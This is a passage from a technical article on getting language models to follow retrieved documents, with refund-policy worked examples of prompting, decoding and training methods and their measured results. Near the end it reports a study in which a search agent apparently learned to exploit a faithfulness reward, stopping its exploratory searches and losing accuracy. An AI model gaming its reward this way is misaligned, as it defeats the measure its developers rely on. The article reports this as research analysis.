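ContextGuard raised the share of solved tasks from 9.64% to 13.85%, and from 10.43% to 15.80% with a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B. The protected lists clearly helped, since the version without them broke 28 more tasks. But ordinary self-refinement broke about as few tasks as the full method, and its main weakness here was that it repaired little.

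With ContextGuard, 92% of the failed drafts still failed. A task can fail because of its format or tone as well as its facts, so these figures don't measure faithfulness alone.

The method can use four model calls where an ordinary template uses one, and each call includes the documents, which average about 10,000 tokens. The reminder in step 1, which repeats the instructions after the passage, adds little computation. Without it, the share of solved tasks was 1.6 points lower, at 12.22%. A developer could add the reminder to any template, though this experiment tested it only as part of the full method.

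An audit can also repeat the original mistake. In ContextGuard, the same model writes and audits the draft. If it wrongly applies the 45 days to faulty goods in the draft, it may well do so again in the audit. It would then list the error as a confirmed fact, and the revision step would keep it.

Suppose a model misreads the policy in 10 answers out of 100. If it repeats half of those misreadings when it audits its answers, five wrong answers get through. A different model that misses 20% of the errors would let only two through. It would still raise some false alarms, four or five if it wrongly flagged 5% of the 90 good answers. Neither audit would catch a misprint in the policy, because both compare the answers with the policy.

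### Finding the facts in dispute

Another approach has the model write down what it remembers and then look for the part of the passage that bears on it. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, do this with four prompts and a search:

1. The model lists what someone would need to know to answer the question.
2. It writes a short background text from memory.
3. It breaks that text into separate facts.
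4. A program splits the passage into chunks and picks those most similar in meaning to the facts.
5. The model drafts an answer from these chunks and judges whether it is reliable and complete. If not, it adds material from the full passage and reasons step by step to a final answer.

For the refund question, the model might write that online shops usually give customers 30 days. The program would search the policy for similar text and find the sentence about 45 days. The model would then receive the disputed fact separately from the rest of the policy.

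The table gives average accuracy on four question sets. Researchers built conflicts into three of them, and the passage's answer counts as correct. The opinion prompt is the "in Bob's opinion" wording with an added instruction.

| Model | Ordinary prompt (%) | Opinion prompt (%) | FaithfulRAG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.8 | 71.4 | 78.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2 | 62.8 | 80.7 |

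These are large gains for a method that needs no training or access to the model's internals. But they come from small models, and a newer model that already follows a plain instruction would gain less. A shop would also have to run four prompts per question, which is a lot for a two-sentence policy. The method makes more sense for long documents in which one disputed fact is easy to miss.

### Context-aware decoding

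Developers who can see a model's logits, its scores for every possible next token, can change how it chooses the next token. The model turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Context-aware decoding runs the model twice for each token, once with the passage and once without. It then favors tokens that the passage made more likely:

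new probability ∝ probability with passage × (probability with passage ÷ probability without passage)^a

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number *a* sets the strength of the effect, and at *a* = 0 nothing changes. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and the division into subtraction, which gives a simple rule for the logits:

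new logit = (1 + a) × logit with passage − a × logit without passage

Here is an invented example for the refund question, with *a* = 1 and only two possible answers:

| Next token | Logit with policy | Logit without policy | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2 × 2.2 − 2.5 = 1.9 |

With the policy in an ordinary prompt, "45" has a probability of e^2.0 ÷ (e^2.0 + e^2.2), or 45%, so the model would probably answer "30". The new logits raise the probability of "45" to e^3.5 ÷ (e^3.5 + e^1.9), or 83%. Including the policy in the prompt had raised the logit for "45" by 1.5 and lowered the one for "30" by 0.3, and with *a* = 1, the rule applies each change a second time.

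The same rule can make a correct answer less likely. Suppose another shop allows 30 days for refunds but mentions 45 days for exchanges. The logits might be 3.0 for "30" and 1.0 for "45" with that policy in the prompt, and 3.5 and 0.5 without it. The ordinary prompt gives the right answer, "30", a probability of 88%. Context-aware decoding lowers this to 73%, because the mention of exchanges made "45" more likely than it was without the policy.

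The method had modest results in Zhang, Xiang and colleagues' tests, raising average accuracy by 1.0 point for Llama and 3.6 points for Qwen but lowering it by 0.6 points for Mistral. It runs the model twice for each token, which roughly doubles the computation, although one run omits the passage and so has less text to process. It also needs the logits, which commercial services often don't provide in full.

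Later versions adjust *a* as the model writes. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaCAD, which sets the strength at each token by how much the model's predictions with and without the passage differ. Another version, CoCoA, also uses the model's confidence.

### Deciding which source to trust

Context-aware decoding treats everything in the prompt as one source, so it can't choose between an old refund policy and a new one. Li, Khondaker and colleagues' own method compares the documents with one another. Before the model answers, it receives each document separately with a yes-or-no question about whether the document has enough information. The document's score is:

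document confidence = probability of "yes" ÷ (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The program then runs the model on each document in parallel. At every token, it combines each document's score with a measure of how sure the model is about the next token given that document. It uses the results to choose one document to follow and one to push away from, and the push is stronger when their scores are further apart.

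To test this, the researchers wrote documents around 568 invented facts about companies, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. Each question came with a correct document and others that were outdated, false or irrelevant. On this dataset and several standard ones, the method performed best in 28 of 30 comparisons.

The method might do worse on real company files. The false documents in this test contained hints of doubt, such as "last I heard", which may have lowered the model's confidence in them. A false document without such hints could score well on both measures, since it would contain enough information to answer the question. The method also has to maintain a separate run for every document, so the computation it needs grows with the number of documents.

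Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, choose between two finished answers, one closed-book and one written with 20 retrieved passages. They measure how likely the model finds each answer in three situations: with only the question, with the question and passages, and with only the passages. Each measurement is the average log probability per token, so numbers closer to zero mean more likely. Two comparisons follow:

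memory margin = passage-based answer's score − closed-book answer's score, with only the question

evidence margin = passage-based answer's gain − closed-book answer's gain

An answer's gain is its score with the question and passages minus its score with only the passages. This subtraction is meant to discount words that are likely just because the passages mention them often. The system picks the passage-based answer if:

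memory margin + 0.5 × evidence margin > −1.5

On two sets of complex questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 37.3 without passages and 36.3 with them, on a score that measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. TrustMargin, which chooses between the two answers to each question, raised the average to 42.6. This was better than always using either source because the passages had evidently helped with some questions and spoiled the answers to others. TrustMargin also improved the results of two smaller Llama models. The system has to write two answers and score each one in three ways, and it can't help when both are wrong.

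The rule could still go wrong for the shop. Suppose that, given only the question, the model scores "45 days" 2.0 lower than "30 days" because 30 is so common. The policy gives "45 days" a gain of 1.2 and "30 days" a gain of 0.6. The total is −2.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = −1.7, so the system would keep "30 days". The model's memory is useful evidence about a public fact but has little bearing on one shop's terms, so a developer using this method for private documents would need a much lower threshold, or no memory margin at all.

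### Training a model to follow the passage

Training can build the preference for passages into the model, so that each answer takes no more computation than before. In an early example, *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They took facts about well-known subjects, had GPT-4 write passages about them, and replaced some of the facts with false ones.

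In one passage, the footballer Bobby Moore is American and Željko Komšić is the president of the United States. The question is who leads Moore's country of citizenship. In the training pair, "Željko Komšić" is the better answer because it follows the passage, and "Charles III" is the worse one because it comes from the model's memory.

The table shows how often four models gave the passage's answer to simpler questions with one false fact.

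| Model | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 74.3 |

The contrast between the two answers seems to have been essential. Training Llama 2 only to imitate the faithful answers raised its rate by less than two points, to 63.2%. Preference training can also make answers less faithful, as with the models that learned to reverse claims they disagreed with, so the choice of answer pairs matters a great deal.

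At the time, GPT-4o followed the passage on 12.1% of these questions. Current models follow false sentences in a document nearly every time when told to use only that document, at least on short trivia. Many developers can therefore probably get the same effect from a plain instruction, but training may still be worthwhile for small models that ignore such instructions.

Newer work trains search agents, which look things up several times before they answer. Developers usually reward these agents only for a correct final answer. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, added small rewards for faithful reasoning:

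reward = correct answer + 0.05 × reasoning fits the search results + 0.02 × answer appears in the reasoning

Each term is 1 or 0. Correctness still counts far more than faithfulness, since a correct answer earns 1.00 with unfaithful reasoning and 1.07 with faithful reasoning, while a wrong answer with faithful reasoning earns 0.07.

Judging the reasoning requires another model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 27,000 examples, and the researchers used most of them to train a smaller judge, which agreed with a human reader in 91 of 100 cases. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on 32 A100 processors, which costs far more than most template authors can afford.

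The version with only the 0.05 reward did best. Averaged over seven question sets, the share of reasoning steps that fitted the search results rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The gain in accuracy is small, but three repeated runs gave similar results. The gain in faithfulness is harder to interpret because the same judge gave the rewards and did the scoring, so the agent may have learned to write in a way that scores well with this judge.

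When the faithfulness reward applied from the start of training, measured faithfulness was even higher, at 76.6%, but only 43.3% of answers were correct. Xu, Wu and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to exploit the reward and stopped trying different ways to search. They therefore rewarded only correct answers at first and added the faithfulness reward gradually after one pass through the training data.

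Training that rewards only correct answers does not seem to improve citations. Khan and Bhuyan ran their four-word test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B, and compared each with the original model. Most of the differences were too small to rule out chance. The one clear change was for the worse, with R-Search's citations moving 3.0 points more often on RAGTruth. The tests would probably have detected an improvement of about seven points, but the agents had been trained to search, and the tests gave them fixed passages instead.

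Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the test to training, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words. This would take little compute because it needs no judge model, but they have not tried it. It might also teach a model to avoid passages that end with a phrase from its answer, without improving its other citations.

### Stronger use of the passage includes its mistakes

Context-aware decoding does not distinguish a true passage from a false one. If a typo changes the refund period in the example above from 45 to 54 days, the probability of "54" rises from 45% to 83%, just as it did for "45". Quote-first prompts have the same weakness, since the model can quote the typo accurately. Context-DPO goes further by using deliberately false passages and rewarding the model for repeating them. Bi, Huang and colleagues report no loss on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but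 its questions normally come without a passage, so the result does not show how the trained models treat a false one.

Pushing a model to rely on a good passage can also make it pick the wrong part of that passage. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues counted two kinds of error on questions with built-in conflicts. In a memory error, the model repeats what it learned in training. In a matching error, it uses the text instead but takes the wrong answer from it.

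| Method | Memory errors, MuSiQue (%) | Matching errors, MuSiQue (%) | Memory errors, SQuAD (%) | Matching errors, SQuAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 13.6 | 5.2 | 16.4 | 7.1 |
| Prompt that favors the passage | 9.0 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 14.1 |
| Decoding that favors the passage | 7.3 | 14.3 | 9.0 | 16.4 |

The decoding method nearly halved memory errors, but matching errors more than doubled, and the total rose on both sets. The prompt reduced the total from 18.8% to 15.4% on MuSiQue and hardly changed it on SQuAD. Averaged over both methods and both sets, memory errors fell by 6.4 points and matching errors rose by 6.7. (The paper's introduction gives these two averages the wrong way round.)

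Some training is meant to reduce matching errors. *PrismRAG* (2025) trains a model to cope with distracting text and reports an average improvement of 5.4% on 12 question sets, using a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. It also did better than LLMQuoter, a method based on extracting quotations. Learning to ignore distracting text would help a model that confuses the refund period with the exchange period, but it would not help with the typing error, because "54 days" is the refund period written in the policy. Catching that error would require an older copy of the policy, another page that gives the right number, or an employee who knows it.
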